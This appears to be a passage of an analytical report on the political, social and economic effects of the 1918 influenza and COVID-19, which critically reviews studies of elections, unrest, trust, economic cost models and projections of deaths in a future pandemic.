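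Bauernschuster and colleagues found no significant effect of influenza on spending in 64 cities, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of almost one standard deviation to a rise of about 0.6 standard deviations. That range is too wide to settle the argument with Blickle either. Their evidence on votes is much stronger, because it covers the whole country and includes elections from before the pandemic. It makes it unlikely that influenza caused a general shift towards the Nazis.

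Influenza's political effects could be indirect. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, cited by Bauernschuster and colleagues, found that influenza deaths also increased votes for the Socialists in Italy. Fear of socialism then helped the Fascists.

### Incumbents during COVID-19

Public reactions to governments varied during COVID-19. Some governments gained support early on, as often happens when a country faces a common threat. In New Zealand, which closed its borders and had very few COVID-19 deaths in 2020, the governing Labour Party's share of the vote rose from 37 percent in 2017 to 50 percent in October 2020. In French local elections, incumbents did better in regions under stricter lockdown.

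Leonardo Baccini, Abel Brodeur and Stephen Weymouth (2021) found that Donald Trump lost more votes in the 2020 US presidential election in counties with more COVID-19 cases. They estimated that he would probably have won with 5 percent fewer cases. To separate the effect of COVID-19 from other differences between counties, they used the share of workers in meat-processing plants to help predict where outbreaks would be worse. Early maps and charts, which could not make that separation, had seemed to show that the disease hardly affected the election, as Arroyo Abad recounts in an article on her research with Maurer.

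That estimate holds only if meat-processing counties would otherwise have voted much as similar counties did. It is plausible mainly because the election was so close. Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin were each decided by less than one percentage point, so even an effect as small as the one in 1918 could have changed the winner. Relief payments also complicate the comparison, because voters may credit a government for money as well as blame it for illness.

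Later elections are harder to interpret. Governing parties lost votes across much of the developed world in 2024, but by then voters were angry about inflation, which had several causes besides the pandemic. It is also hard to separate a government's handling of the disease from its luck, since an island state like New Zealand could keep the virus out in a way that France or the United States could not.

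### Why some governments were vulnerable

A higher death rate did not make a government more likely to fall in 1918–1920. The death rates below are estimates by Barro and colleagues, except for Western Samoa's.

| Place | Influenza deaths (share of population) | Political outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Western Samoa | 22% | New Zealand ruled until 1962 |
| India | 5.2% | Britain ruled until 1947 |
| South Africa | 3.4% | The governing party stayed in power until 1924 |
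| Germany | 0.8% | The monarchy fell in November 1918 |
| United States | 0.5% | The president's party lost Congress in 1918 |

None of these cases is good evidence that influenza brought down a government. Germany's monarchy is the most plausible candidate because it collapsed at the height of the second wave, but military defeat and hunger had already left it with few defenders. Colonial governments survived much heavier losses, partly because they had troops and did not need their subjects' votes.

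Influenza did the most political damage where people could trace the deaths to a particular official decision. In Western Samoa, people knew which ship had brought the virus and who had let it in, and the quarantine in American Samoa showed that a different decision could have prevented the deaths. Most Germans and Americans had no such comparison, and the war gave them stronger reasons to judge their leaders. Americans could also punish the party in power through elections, without overthrowing the state. Before November 1918, Germans could elect a parliament but not vote out the chancellor, whom the emperor appointed.

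## Panic, cooperation and unrest

Most governments survived the influenza of 1918, but a severe epidemic can damage relations between ordinary people. If neighbours stop helping each other, the sick go without food and water. Frightened people may also look for someone to blame. In 1918 some healthy people abandoned the sick, but many others nursed strangers at considerable risk, and riots over influenza were rare. Research on other epidemics suggests that protest usually falls while a disease is spreading, but whether it rises afterwards is less clear.

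### Philadelphia in October 1918

Philadelphia lost 4,597 people in the worst week of October, and its public services nearly collapsed. According to the Department of Health and Human Services' *The Great Pandemic*, the city's only morgue was built for 36 bodies but held more than 500, stacked in the hallways. Police, firemen, rubbish collectors and city administrators fell ill. So many operators were absent that the telephone company asked people to make only essential calls, at a time when families needed to reach doctors.

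Philadelphia opened five more morgues in cold-storage plants. Road crews used steam shovels to dig trenches for graves, and prisoners and trainee priests buried the dead. Thomas Jefferson University's *Philadelphia 1918* describes volunteers who drove horse-drawn carts through the streets, calling for bodies. Medical students who went into the poorer districts met crowds begging for help. By 17 October, police were guarding the hospitals and using their patrol cars as ambulances. The crowds in these accounts wanted doctors and nurses, and the accounts don't mention looting.

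Private organisations did much of the relief work. Penn Nursing's *Keep Calm, Don't Panic* describes how Emergency Aid, a charity run by wealthy women, and 12 other groups divided the city into nursing districts. They also opened a 24-hour telephone centre in a department store, which people could call for information or to ask for a nurse. School kitchens fed tens of thousands of people, according to Penn Nursing's *1918 Flu timeline*.

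The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Philadelphia Nurses and the Spanish Influenza Pandemic of 1918* reports that a nursing superintendent offered to send first-year students home. All of them chose to stay, and six died of influenza.

But there were not enough volunteers. According to the historian John Barry's *The Great Influenza* (2004), Emergency Aid's leaders complained that many women still held back, even after hearing of families in which everyone was ill and the children were starving. Help failed more completely in parts of rural Kentucky. *Epidemics and Trust*, by Aassve, Alfani and colleagues, quotes a Red Cross report that people there starved although food was available, because their healthy neighbours were too frightened to approach them.

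### Two views of fear

Barry argues that fear broke social ties in 1918 and that officials made this worse by lying. To protect wartime morale, they told people there was little to worry about while many were dying. In his account, people stopped believing the authorities and then stopped relying on each other. His main lesson is that officials should tell the public the truth, however alarming. The evidence for the fear is good, but mostly consists of striking local reports. It is harder to show that dishonesty caused the breakdown, because people had good reason to fear infection whatever officials told them.

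Sociologists who study disasters generally find that panic is uncommon. Enrico Quarantelli, who helped found the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University in 1963, studied how people behaved in earthquakes, floods and explosions. He found that headlong flight and looting were uncommon, and that relatives and neighbours usually carried out the first rescues. *On order and disorder during the COVID‐19 pandemic* describes a large body of later research with similar results. People in danger often come to see themselves as one group with a common fate, which makes them willing to help strangers.

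These findings may not fully apply to epidemics. After an earthquake, most of the danger has usually passed by the time neighbours start digging, and help can arrive from undamaged towns. In an epidemic, helpers can catch the disease and take it home to their children. Suppose nursing the sick raised a volunteer's chance of falling ill in 1918 from 30 to 60 percent. At the American case fatality rate of 1.6 percent, there would be about one extra death for every 200 volunteers, and probably more among young adults. The need for help also lasted for weeks, and neighbouring towns had their own sick to look after.

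Staying at home is also ambiguous as evidence of social breakdown. Penn Nursing's *Calm, Cool, Courageous* describes Philadelphians who avoided crowds and spoke to nobody, which was roughly what health officials had asked of them. A better test is whether people found ways to help at a distance, such as leaving food on a doorstep. Philadelphia's kitchens and telephone centre show that many did, but the Kentucky report shows that people could not always count on such help.

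### San Francisco's mask orders

San Francisco is Barry's example of a city that was honest with its people. Its leaders told residents plainly to wear a mask and save their lives, and volunteers kept services running. But the city also had the best-known resistance to a health measure in 1918–19.

Police arrested nearly 300 people in the autumn of 1918 for not wearing a mask or wearing one improperly, according to Lansing City Pulse's *Maskers and slackers a century ago*. Fines ranged from $5 to $50. In one case, a health inspector and a man without a mask exchanged gunfire, injuring two bystanders. The city dropped the mask order in November.

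Cases began to rise again in December, and the health officer, William Hassler, asked the city to require masks again. The Board of Supervisors refused on 19 December, and one member called the order unfair to businessmen. The board approved the order on 17 January 1919. The Saturday Evening Post's *The Mask Slackers of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* reports that a resident at that meeting announced a new Anti-Mask League, which would oppose compulsory masks "by lawful means". The League held public meetings, but the city soon withdrew the order and the movement faded.

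The League protested against a rule, and it appeared months after the epidemic's most frightening weeks. Some of the doubts about masks were reasonable. Detroit's health commissioner thought that gauze masks were too flimsy to work, and many people wore even thinner ones. San Francisco had one of the higher death rates among American cities, but PolitiFact concluded that nobody can say whether the protests contributed to it. The episode suggests that honesty can win cooperation in an emergency but may not keep it for months, especially once people doubt that a measure works.

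Disputes over masks turned violent again during COVID-19. *Occurrences of Workplace Violence Related to the COVID-19 Pandemic* examines violence against American workers between March 2020 and August 2021, some of it over efforts to control the virus, and compares it with resistance to masks in 1918.

### Trust among the descendants of migrants

Nobody surveyed trust in 1918, so Aassve and colleagues looked for evidence of it in later generations. They used the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans for decades whether most people can be trusted. Parents pass some of their attitudes on to their children, so the answers of migrants' descendants may partly reflect how trusting people were in the countries their families left.

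The researchers divided about 15,000 respondents from the 1978–2018 surveys into two groups, according to whether their ancestors had probably arrived before the pandemic or later. They estimated trust in both groups for each of 18 countries of origin, adjusting for age, income, education and other characteristics. They then tested whether trust had fallen more in countries with higher influenza mortality.

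Each additional death per 1,000 people lowered trust by 1.4 percentage points. At the sample's average death rate of 7.4 per 1,000, that is a fall of about 10 points from around 47 percent. Trust in medicine also fell, but the deaths had no significant effect on trust in the federal government.

The calculation's main weakness is that it uses eight variables to explain only 18 changes in trust. Without the control variables, the estimated effect is half as large. Arrival dates are guesses based on a respondent's year of birth and an assumed 25 years between generations. Some of the "later" migrants may have left before 1918, and others may have been born after the pandemic. The United States also tightened its immigration laws in the 1920s, which could have changed what kind of people came from each country.

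The result could depend heavily on uncertain death rates, such as Russia's. Aassve and colleagues use Johnson and Mueller's figures, in which Russia has the lowest mortality of the 18 countries. Trust among descendants of Russian migrants rose from 39 to 42 percent, which fits the theory. But Barro and colleagues estimate that Russia lost 1.87 percent of its people, almost as large a share as Mexico, the worst-hit country in the sample. If they are right, the rise in trust is evidence against the theory.

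The results also conflict with Barry's argument that official lies destroyed trust. Trust fell more in neutral countries, by 2.2 points for each death per 1,000, than in countries at war, where governments censored the news. Aassve and colleagues suggest that people in neutral countries understood better how bad the epidemic was. They still recommend open and accurate information during a pandemic, though their finding does little to support this.

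More recent evidence is mixed. *Understanding crisis dynamics during public health emergencies*, a 2026 review, reports that people in China who were more exposed to the risks of COVID-19 had less trust in others and in political institutions. By contrast, research cited by Aassve and colleagues found that effective government action had raised trust in the authorities after the West African Ebola epidemic, with no strong effect on trust between people. A loss of trust after a severe influenza pandemic is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

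### Which epidemics led to violence

In *Epidemics, pandemics, and social conflict*, Jedwab, Khan and colleagues (2021) reviewed historical research on epidemics from ancient Athens to Ebola to learn why some led to attacks on minorities, doctors or officials while others did not. The table gives the fatality rates they report for six epidemics.

| Epidemic | Share of the sick who died | Collective violence |
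|---|---|---|
| Black Death, Europe, 1347–1352 | 70% | Massacres and expulsions of Jews |
| Yellow fever, Philadelphia, 1793 | 7.5–50% | None |
| Cholera, Britain and Russia, 1830–1832 | 50% | Riots against doctors and officials |
| Plague, India, 1896–1898 | 30–60% | Riots against British health measures |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 2.5% | No major riots |
| Ebola, West Africa, 2014–2016 | 50% | Attacks on health workers and officials |

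The influenza figure is too low for the whole world, but even 6 percent would be among the lowest in the table. Jedwab and colleagues found few cases of scapegoating in 1918, although the war had intensified national hatreds and many Americans already resented immigrants. Health officials in American cities often worked with immigrant leaders to explain the rules.

Violence appears more likely when a disease has distressing symptoms, kills many children, or is only partly understood. Existing tensions between groups add to the danger, and so do authorities who encourage blame or use heavy-handed measures. Influenza in 1918 had mostly familiar symptoms, and people already knew that germs spread disease.

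The 2021 article surveys historical cases without a statistical test, and its explanations come from the same cases they are meant to explain. Its conclusion about deadliness is especially uncertain. It says conflict is more likely when an epidemic is less lethal, whereas Economics Observatory's *Past plagues*, by largely the same researchers, says deadlier diseases are more likely to bring violence. Historical records may also exaggerate the link between epidemics and violence, because chroniclers had more reason to write about a massacre than about a town that stayed calm.

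Censolo and Morelli (2020), in *COVID-19 and the Potential Consequences for Social Stability*, selected 57 major epidemics between the Black Death and 1920 and found only four revolts during them that had no evident connection with the disease. In the regions affected by five cholera epidemics, they counted 39 revolts in the ten years before the epidemics and 71 in the ten years after, with an increase in all five cases. They suggest that epidemics temporarily suppress unrelated protests while grievances build up.

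The count of four revolts means little unless we know how many to expect in the same number of ordinary years, and it leaves out uprisings about the disease itself. The cholera comparison includes no regions that escaped the disease, so any general rise in unrest during the century would look like an effect of cholera. Its periods also overlap. The first epidemic ended in 1824 and the second lasted from 1827 to 1835, so most of the decade after the first fell during the second. Censolo and Morelli call the evidence exploratory.

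### Protest during and after epidemics

The International Monetary Fund has produced better statistics for recent decades. In *Social Repercussions of Pandemics*, Barrett and Chen (2021) used an index based on how often major newspapers report protests, riots or revolutions in a country. They counted large jumps in the index as episodes of unrest and found 569 in 130 countries since the mid-1980s. They then compared the dates of these episodes with a database of epidemics and natural disasters.

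In a typical month, a country had about a 1 percent chance of major unrest. After an epidemic, the chance fell by around 0.2 percentage points, or a fifth. There was no clear fall after floods, storms, droughts or earthquakes. Barrett and Chen think the difference is that epidemics make it dangerous or illegal to gather in crowds, because any disaster can increase support for the government or disrupt transport.

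Earlier that year, the IMF article *COVID's Long Shadow* (Barrett, Chen and Li, 2021) had warned that unrest would return. It reported that the risk of riots and demonstrations rises over time after an epidemic, and that major government crises are more likely in the following two years. The later analysis does not support the claim about riots and demonstrations. In its simplest version, the monthly chance of unrest averaged 0.28 points below normal over two years and 0.25 points below over four. It therefore averaged about 0.22 points below normal in the third and fourth years, which makes a delayed rise unlikely. Countries with more epidemics do have more unrest overall, but other problems may cause both.

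Applying these results to a 1918-scale pandemic is risky, because the average epidemic in the database killed only 164 people. Barrett and Chen tried to isolate more serious outbreaks by using epidemics in neighbouring countries to predict them. This method produced an estimated fall in unrest of about 2.5 percentage points, which is larger than the average unrest rate of 1 percent, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

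In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the number of major episodes of unrest worldwide fell to its lowest level in almost five years. On the day a country confirmed its first case, the chance of unrest was 55 percent below its earlier average, though this estimate is only weakly statistically significant. The evidence that unrest fell during strict lockdowns is stronger. The recorded drop could reflect news about the virus crowding out reports of protests, although American newspapers still covered the demonstrations heavily after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020.

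Those demonstrations also showed that fear of infection does not stop people from gathering when they are angry enough about something else. Barrett and Chen's daily data end in March 2021, so they exclude much of what followed. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against years of strict pandemic controls, and the government abandoned most of the controls within weeks.

### When disorder is likely

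A disease that falls hardest on one group is most likely to cause unrest when people suspect that someone intended the harm. Cholera killed mainly the urban poor, and many of them believed that doctors were poisoning them on behalf of the rich. Crowds attacked hospitals in Britain and killed medical staff in Russia. Yellow fever killed many poor Irish immigrants in New Orleans in 1853 but did not cause riots. Influenza harmed the poor most in 1918, but it also struck soldiers, officials and prime ministers, which made it harder to see as a plot.

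Coercion by a distrusted government has provoked violence even during epidemics that killed far fewer people than the 1918 influenza. During the plague of 1896–1898, British officials in India sent patients to segregation camps, burned their belongings and had male doctors examine women by force. Peaceful protests failed, and riots followed. The plague killed about a million Indians. Influenza killed at least ten times as many in 1918 without similar riots over health measures, probably because the authorities imposed far fewer. *Community trust of government and non-governmental organizations during the 2014-16 Ebola epidemic* identifies mistrust as a major obstacle to controlling Ebola. In one attack, people murdered eight members of a visiting delegation that included doctors and journalists.

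Shortages of food or income can cause unrest without an epidemic. In the summer of 1918, before the deadliest wave of influenza reached Japan, soaring rice prices set off riots in hundreds of towns and brought down the government. A pandemic could have the same effect if it interrupted wages or food supplies for long enough, and Philadelphia's kitchens may have helped to prevent this. The timing of such unrest would be hard to predict. Research cited by Barrett and Chen found that social and economic conditions are only weakly related to when unrest breaks out, and that the best predictor is recent unrest in the same country or a neighbouring one.

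## Models of what a 1918-scale pandemic would cost today

Estimates of what a 1918-scale pandemic would cost in its first year range from 0.3 percent of GDP in Canada to more than half of GDP in Hong Kong. Most are based on the assumption that about a third of the population would fall ill. They differ mainly in their assumptions about how healthy people would behave. COVID-19 cost the world about as much as some economists had predicted for a 1918-scale pandemic, although it killed a far smaller share of the population.

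### From infections to lost output

A modeller starts with an attack rate, a case fatality rate and the number of working days each sick person misses, which together give the loss of labour. The modeller then assumes how much less people will spend on travel, restaurants and similar services, and how much firms' operating costs will rise. A computer model calculates how wages, prices, investment and trade respond. The loss is the gap between the resulting GDP and a forecast without a pandemic, so if the economy would otherwise have grown by 3 percent, a loss of 4 percent means that it shrinks by about 1 percent.

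Suppose a country produces $100 billion a year, and influenza strikes 30 percent of its workers and kills 2 percent of those who fall ill. Survivors miss 10 of the year's 250 working days, and those who die lose half a year's work on average. The country loses about 1.5 percent of its labour that year, including 0.3 percentage points from deaths. If output falls in proportion, this costs $1.5 billion.

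If avoidance behaviour also cuts spending on those services by 60 percent for three months, that costs another $1.5 billion. The labour loss already includes about $0.15 billion of this, because some of the sick workers would have had no customers to serve, so the total is $2.85 billion. If households spent a third of the money they saved on other things, and firms could meet the extra demand, the avoidance loss would fall to $1 billion. Large models calculate such shifts for every industry and country.

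In this example, a virus a quarter as deadly could cost far more if people avoided the same services for a whole year. The labour loss would fall only to $1.3 billion, avoidance would cost $6 billion, and the total would be about $7.1 billion.

### McKibbin and Sidorenko's worst case

The most quoted modelling exercise dates from February 2006, when many governments feared a pandemic of H5N1 bird flu. Sidorenko and McKibbin (2006), in *Global Macroeconomic Consequences of Pandemic Influenza*, modelled four pandemics, labelled mild, moderate, severe and ultra. Their model divides the world into 20 countries and regions with six industries each. McKibbin and Sidorenko (2007), in *The Global Costs of an Influenza Pandemic*, explain that each pandemic reduces the labour force, raises business costs and shifts spending away from services that involve close contact. Investors also demand higher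 returns in countries they consider risky, so money moves to North America and Europe.

McKibbin and Sidorenko assumed an attack rate of 30 percent and case fatality rates in the United States from 0.02 percent in the mild scenario to 2.3 percent in the ultra scenario. They adjusted deaths in other countries for air traffic, population density and health care. In the severe scenario, 1.1 percent of the world's population dies, or 71 million people in 2006. In the ultra scenario, 2.2 percent dies, or 142 million. If the 1918 pandemic killed 30 to 40 million people, or 1.6 to 2.1 percent of the world's population, its death rate was between those of the severe and ultra scenarios.

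| Region | Deaths, ultra | GDP loss, severe | GDP loss, ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.7% | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Europe | 1.0% | 4.3% | 8.0% |
| China | 2.2% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| Indonesia | 5.4% | 9.2% | 18.0% |
| Philippines | 5.2% | 19.3% | 37.8% |
| Hong Kong | 2.4% | 26.8% | 53.5% |

Hong Kong has almost the same death rate as China but loses nearly six times as much of its GDP. On McKibbin and Sidorenko's index of services exposed to a pandemic, Hong Kong scores more than 35 percent and China less than 2 percent. Hong Kong also ties its currency to the US dollar, so it has to raise interest rates when investors withdraw their money, which deepens the slump. Hong Kong, which was already rich, is the only economy in the results that loses more than half of its GDP. *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2018) nevertheless reports losses of over 50 percent in some low- and middle-income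 countries.

The study's best-known figure, a loss of 12.6 percent of world GDP in the ultra scenario, also looks too high. The United States and Europe, which produced about half of the world's output, lose 5.5 and 8.0 percent, so the other regions would have to lose about 19 percent on average for the world total to reach 12.6 percent. Only Hong Kong, the Philippines and Singapore lose that much. McKibbin and Sidorenko put the loss at $4.4 trillion. That is about 9 percent of the $49.6 trillion that World Bank economists gave as world GDP for 2006, and it fits the regional results much better.

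Higher business costs cause most of the economic damage in the worst scenarios, and they are the hardest input to check. McKibbin and Sidorenko based their cost and spending shocks on the 2003 epidemic of SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed nearly 800 people, and increased them in line with deaths. When deaths double between the severe and ultra scenarios, the GDP loss nearly doubles in every region. But fear does not necessarily grow in proportion to deaths. SARS kept many people out of restaurants after very few deaths, and more deaths could not have reduced spending by customers who had already stopped going.

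Even the economic cost of SARS is disputed. Jong-Wha Lee and McKibbin estimated that it reduced Hong Kong's GDP by 2.6 percent in 2003, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *A Potential Influenza Pandemic* (2005), a report for the US Senate. But Alan Siu and Richard Wong concluded that forecasts of a 1.2-point loss had been too pessimistic.

### The World Bank and the Congressional Budget Office

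The World Bank is often quoted as saying that a severe pandemic would cost about 5 percent of world GDP and that efforts to avoid infection would cause 60 percent of the loss, but these numbers come from two different models. *Evaluating the Economic Consequences of Avian Influenza* (Burns, van der Mensbrugghe and Timmer, 2006) took the first, a loss of 4.8 percent, from McKibbin and Sidorenko's severe scenario. The second comes from the paper's own simulation, which gave a loss of 3.1 percent. Deaths caused 0.4 points of that loss, illness and absence 0.9, and efforts to avoid infection 1.9 (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding).

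*Pandemic Risk* (Jonas, 2013) paired a 4.8 percent loss with a breakdown that matches the smaller estimate of 3.1 percent, and Fan and colleagues repeated this pairing. *World Bank says flu pandemic could cost $3 trillion* (CIDRAP News, 2008) reported that the Bank had raised its estimate from 3.1 to 4.8 percent, with no reason given. The 2006 paper already contained both figures, so the Bank may have switched from one to the other.

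The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, made a simpler calculation for the United States. In its severe scenario, 30 percent of workers outside farming fall ill, 2.5 percent of those die, and survivors miss three weeks through illness, caring for others or fear. If each death costs a full year's work, the share of labour lost is:

0.30 × (0.975 × 3/52 + 0.025) = 2.4%

After adjusting for the less affected farm sector and for differences in productivity between sectors, the office estimated a GDP loss of about 2¼ percent. It then assumed that spending on entertainment, hotels and restaurants would fall by 80 percent for three months. It also assumed falls of 67 percent in transport and 10 percent in shops and manufacturing, and a 15 percent rise in health care. After removing the overlap with lost labour, it estimated a further loss of about 2 percent. The total loss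 of 4¼ percent is about the same as in a typical American recession since the Second World War.

| Assumption or result | Congressional Budget Office (United States) | Burns and colleagues (world) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, share of population | 0.75% | 1.08% |
| Working days lost per worker, apart from deaths | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Fall in restaurant spending | 80% for three months | 20% for a year |
| GDP loss from deaths and absence | 2¼% | 1.3% |
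| GDP loss from avoidance | 2% | 1.9% |

The two exercises make almost the same assumption about restaurants, since an 80 percent fall for three months equals a 20 percent fall over a year. Their estimated losses from avoidance are also nearly equal. Most of the difference between the totals comes from absence from work. Burns and colleagues assumed that most of the sick would miss only two days, then doubled all sick days to allow for carers and people who stay home for fear of infection.

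The 60 percent share of losses attributed to avoidance therefore depends on the assumed 20 percent fall in travel, tourism and restaurant meals. If losses changed in proportion to that fall, avoidance would cost about 1 percent of world GDP with a 10 percent fall and about 4 percent with a 40 percent fall. Burns and colleagues called their simulations "purely illustrative".

### How past epidemics change the estimates

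The Congressional Budget Office's *A Potential Influenza Pandemic* (2006), an update of its earlier report, includes several other estimates. The Australian Treasury's model gave a loss of nearly 6 percent of Australian GDP from a pandemic a third as deadly as that of 1918. That study, *A primer on the macroeconomic effects of an influenza pandemic* (Kennedy, Thomson and Vujanovic, 2006), found that lower confidence and a large short-term loss of labour probably mattered most. The New Zealand Treasury estimated a loss of 5 to 10 percent for a severe pandemic.

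Steven James and Timothy Sargent of Canada's finance department estimated that a pandemic with 1918 mortality would reduce Canadian GDP by only 0.3 to 1.1 percent. They relied on economic records from past epidemics and found that the 1918 pandemic had lowered American GDP by about 0.5 percent. New Yorkers, for example, made only slightly fewer subway and streetcar trips. The small loss agrees with Velde's finding of a brief recession, but the forecast is sound only if people today would behave as Americans did in 1918. The forecast is also much lower than Barro and colleagues' estimate of 6 percent for the world, which includes countries with far more deaths.

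*The Global Economic Effects of Pandemic Influenza* (Verikios, Sullivan and colleagues, 2011) compares two hypothetical pandemics that each kill roughly 8 to 10 million people. One infects 2 percent of the world's population and kills about 7 percent of those infected. The other infects 24 percent and kills 0.5 percent of them. The pandemic with fewer infections reduces world GDP by 0.27 percent in the first year, and the one with more infections reduces it by 3.3 percent.

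This difference depends heavily on how the model treats tourism. Verikios and colleagues assumed that tourism would fall in proportion to the number of infections, and twice as steeply for the deadlier virus. With 2 percent of people infected, the deadlier virus reduces tourism by less than 5 percent. But during SARS, visitor arrivals in Hong Kong fell by 63 percent, with only about 1,800 cases among nearly seven million people. The model therefore probably understates the cost of a rare but frightening disease. Its result for the widespread virus is more believable, and shows how a pandemic with a low fatality rate can still be very expensive.

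Two American studies also found that avoidance greatly affects losses. Dixon, Lee and colleagues (2010), in *Effects on the U.S. of an H1N1 epidemic*, used a quarterly model and found potentially severe losses in the worst quarter but much smaller ones over the year. The results were especially sensitive to changes in demand. Insurance Journal's *Study* (2016) describes a milder pandemic that would cost the United States $25.4 billion without vaccination, rising to $45.3 billion when avoidance and the ways people and firms adapt are included.

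### COVID-19 as a test

Research cited in *Demographic Analysis of Mortality Changes Associated With the COVID‐19 Pandemic in Japan* (Okada and Nishiura, 2025) estimated that COVID-19 caused 14.9 to 15.9 million excess deaths by the end of 2021. That is about 0.2 percent of the world's population, close to the death rate in McKibbin and Sidorenko's moderate scenario, in which world GDP falls by 2 percent.

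The actual loss in 2020 was about three times as large. In January of that year, the International Monetary Fund forecast that world GDP would grow by 3.3 percent. It fell by around 3 percent instead, which left output about 6 percent below the forecast, a larger shortfall than in the severe scenario with 71 million deaths. Most of the excess deaths occurred in 2021, when output was already recovering, so they cannot explain the slump. In Hong Kong, where political unrest had already caused a recession, GDP fell by more than 6 percent in 2020, although COVID-19 killed fewer than 200 people there that year.

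In 2020, people avoided some activities much more than the models had assumed. Airlines carried about 60 percent fewer passengers that year, three times the fall in Burns and colleagues' simulation. Health care shrank, although the Congressional Budget Office had assumed it would grow. American hospitals postponed routine operations in the spring, and spending fell even as COVID-19 patients filled some wards.

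In 2020, many governments closed schools, shops and workplaces for weeks or months, which was far more than the modellers had expected. McKibbin and Sidorenko's scenarios assume that efforts to limit the spread would work no better than in earlier epidemics, according to Burns and colleagues. The Congressional Budget Office expected quarantine and travel restrictions to have little effect on total deaths. But fear also caused much of the economic damage. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared neighbouring American areas with different rules and found that visits to businesses fell by 60 percent, with legal restrictions explaining only 7 percentage points of the fall. Their study covers only the early months of the pandemic in the United States, and closures may have mattered more where governments enforced stricter rules.

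Remote work prevented part of the loss. In May 2020, about a third of American workers were working from home because of the pandemic. If all of them had been idle for two months instead, the year's GDP would have been about 5.6 percent lower, assuming their output was average. This is an upper limit, because many would have gone to their workplaces if they could not work from home. The Congressional Budget Office had expected home working and online shopping to help, and assumed no fall in demand for finance or professional services.

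The effect of government support on GDP is harder to estimate. In March 2020, the US Congress approved about $2.2 trillion in relief, roughly 10 percent of a year's GDP. American households' total disposable income rose that year even though output fell, so many people who lost their jobs could still pay rent and buy goods. This helped prevent a longer recession. But support also made it easier to keep businesses closed, so it may have increased the immediate loss of output while reducing hardship. Poorer governments could not borrow as much, and would have the same difficulty in an influenza pandemic.

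After COVID-19, James and Sargent's low estimate for a modern 1918-scale pandemic is hard to believe. If deaths reached about 2 percent of the world's population, a first-year loss of 5 to 10 percent of GDP seems more plausible. The loss could be smaller if the outbreak ended within a few months, as influenza waves often have. It could also be larger, because the losses from COVID-19 don't show what happens when a virus kills many people of working age.

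### What the models leave out

The models treat workers as more interchangeable than they are. The Congressional Budget Office multiplied lost employment by the average output per worker in each broad sector, and Verikios and colleagues let workers of the same skill level move freely between industries. A cook cannot replace a power station operator, so output can fall by a much larger percentage than employment. But the Congressional Budget Office also ignored the possibility that the remaining workers would produce more, which would reduce the loss.

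The models also omit bank failures. McKibbin and Sidorenko made investment more expensive in risky countries, but did not model one bank's failure causing others to fail. The Congressional Budget Office expected more people and firms to default on their debts, but did not estimate the damage to lenders. In 2020, central banks lent freely and governments supported borrowers, so COVID-19 did not show what would happen without such help.

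Jonas warns that failures in security, food, power and banking could trigger one another, and compares a severe pandemic to a global war. None of the GDP estimates above accounts for public order breaking down. Since riots were rare in 1918, the omission probably makes little difference to most scenarios, but it could matter greatly if food supplies or wages stopped for weeks.

GDP also leaves out the value of the lives lost. The Congressional Budget Office's calculation counts a worker's death as the loss of one year's output and a retired person's death as no loss. The office acknowledged that society would pay far more than the lost GDP to avoid a pandemic, and Fan and colleagues value the lives lost at several times the lost income.

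## Estimating how deadly the next influenza pandemic would be

Models of economic cost start from an assumed number of deaths. For a repeat of 1918, published estimates and simple calculations range from 21 million to 230 million deaths. Researchers reach these figures by taking the 1918 death rate and deciding how much wealth and medicine would now reduce it. Once a new virus is spreading, they can also estimate its severity from the first cases, but these estimates can be badly wrong. H5N1 bird flu has killed people in almost half of recorded cases worldwide, but H5 bird flu has killed people in only 4 percent of recorded cases in the United States since 2024.

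### Rescaling 1918

The simplest method applies the share of people who died in 1918–1920 to today's population of about 8.3 billion. If 1.8 billion people were alive in 1918, a toll of 17.4 million is equivalent to 80 million deaths today, and a toll of 50 million to 230 million. Assuming 1.9 billion instead lowers these results by about 5 percent. The more likely toll of 30 to 40 million is equivalent to roughly 130 to 185 million deaths today. Barro and colleagues estimated a death rate of about 2 percent, which was equivalent to 150 to 160 million deaths when they wrote in 2020 and is equivalent to about 170 million now.

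These figures assume that a modern population would be as poor, hungry and short of medicine as that of 1918. In *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, Murray and colleagues allowed for higher incomes by using the relation between income and mortality in 1918–1920 to predict each country's deaths based on its 2004 income. They estimated 62 million deaths (10th to 90th percentile, 51 to 81 million), 96 percent of them in poorer countries.

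According to CIDRAP News, the data covered 27 countries, 24 American states and nine Indian provinces. Income explained about half of the variation in mortality, and a 10 percent higher income was associated with 9 to 10 percent fewer deaths. At that rate, a country with twice the income would have roughly half the death rate. A country that lost 2 percent of its people in 1918 and has since become four times as rich would now lose about 0.5 percent.

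The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson thought the assumed income effect might be too optimistic, since it put mortality in rich countries at a third of its 1918 level. The study's prediction for the United States was 297,000 deaths, or 0.1 percent of the population, while the US health department was planning for 1.9 million. No country in 1918 was as rich as the United States was in 2004, so the prediction depends on the relation between income and mortality holding at incomes far above those where anyone had observed it.

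The objection matters a great deal for rich countries but less for the world total. Developed countries accounted for only about 2.5 million of the predicted deaths, or 4 percent. Tripling that number would raise the world total from 62 to 67 million. A weaker income effect in poorer countries would change the total much more. If a country's income has tripled since 1918, the study's formula puts its death rate at a third of the 1918 level. If the effect were half as strong, the rate would fall only to 58 percent of that level.

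Ferguson also pointed out that nobody knew how a pandemic would affect the 35 million people who then had HIV, a virus that did not exist in 1918. Osterholm doubted that patients in rich countries would fare better than patients did in 1918, partly because hospitals there had hardly any spare capacity. COVID-19 confirmed that hospitals can fill up quickly.

AIR Worldwide, a company that models disasters for insurers, gave an even lower estimate of 21 to 33 million deaths in a modern repeat of 1918.

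| Projection | World population | Deaths (millions) | Main adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 toll of 50 million, rescaled | 8.3 billion | 230 | None |
| Barro and colleagues' death rate | About 7.7 billion | 150–160 | None |
| 1918 toll of 17.4 million, rescaled | 8.3 billion | 80 | None |
| Murray and colleagues | 6.4 billion | 62 (51–81) | Income |
| AIR Worldwide | About 7.5 billion | 21–33 | Modern medicine and other changes |

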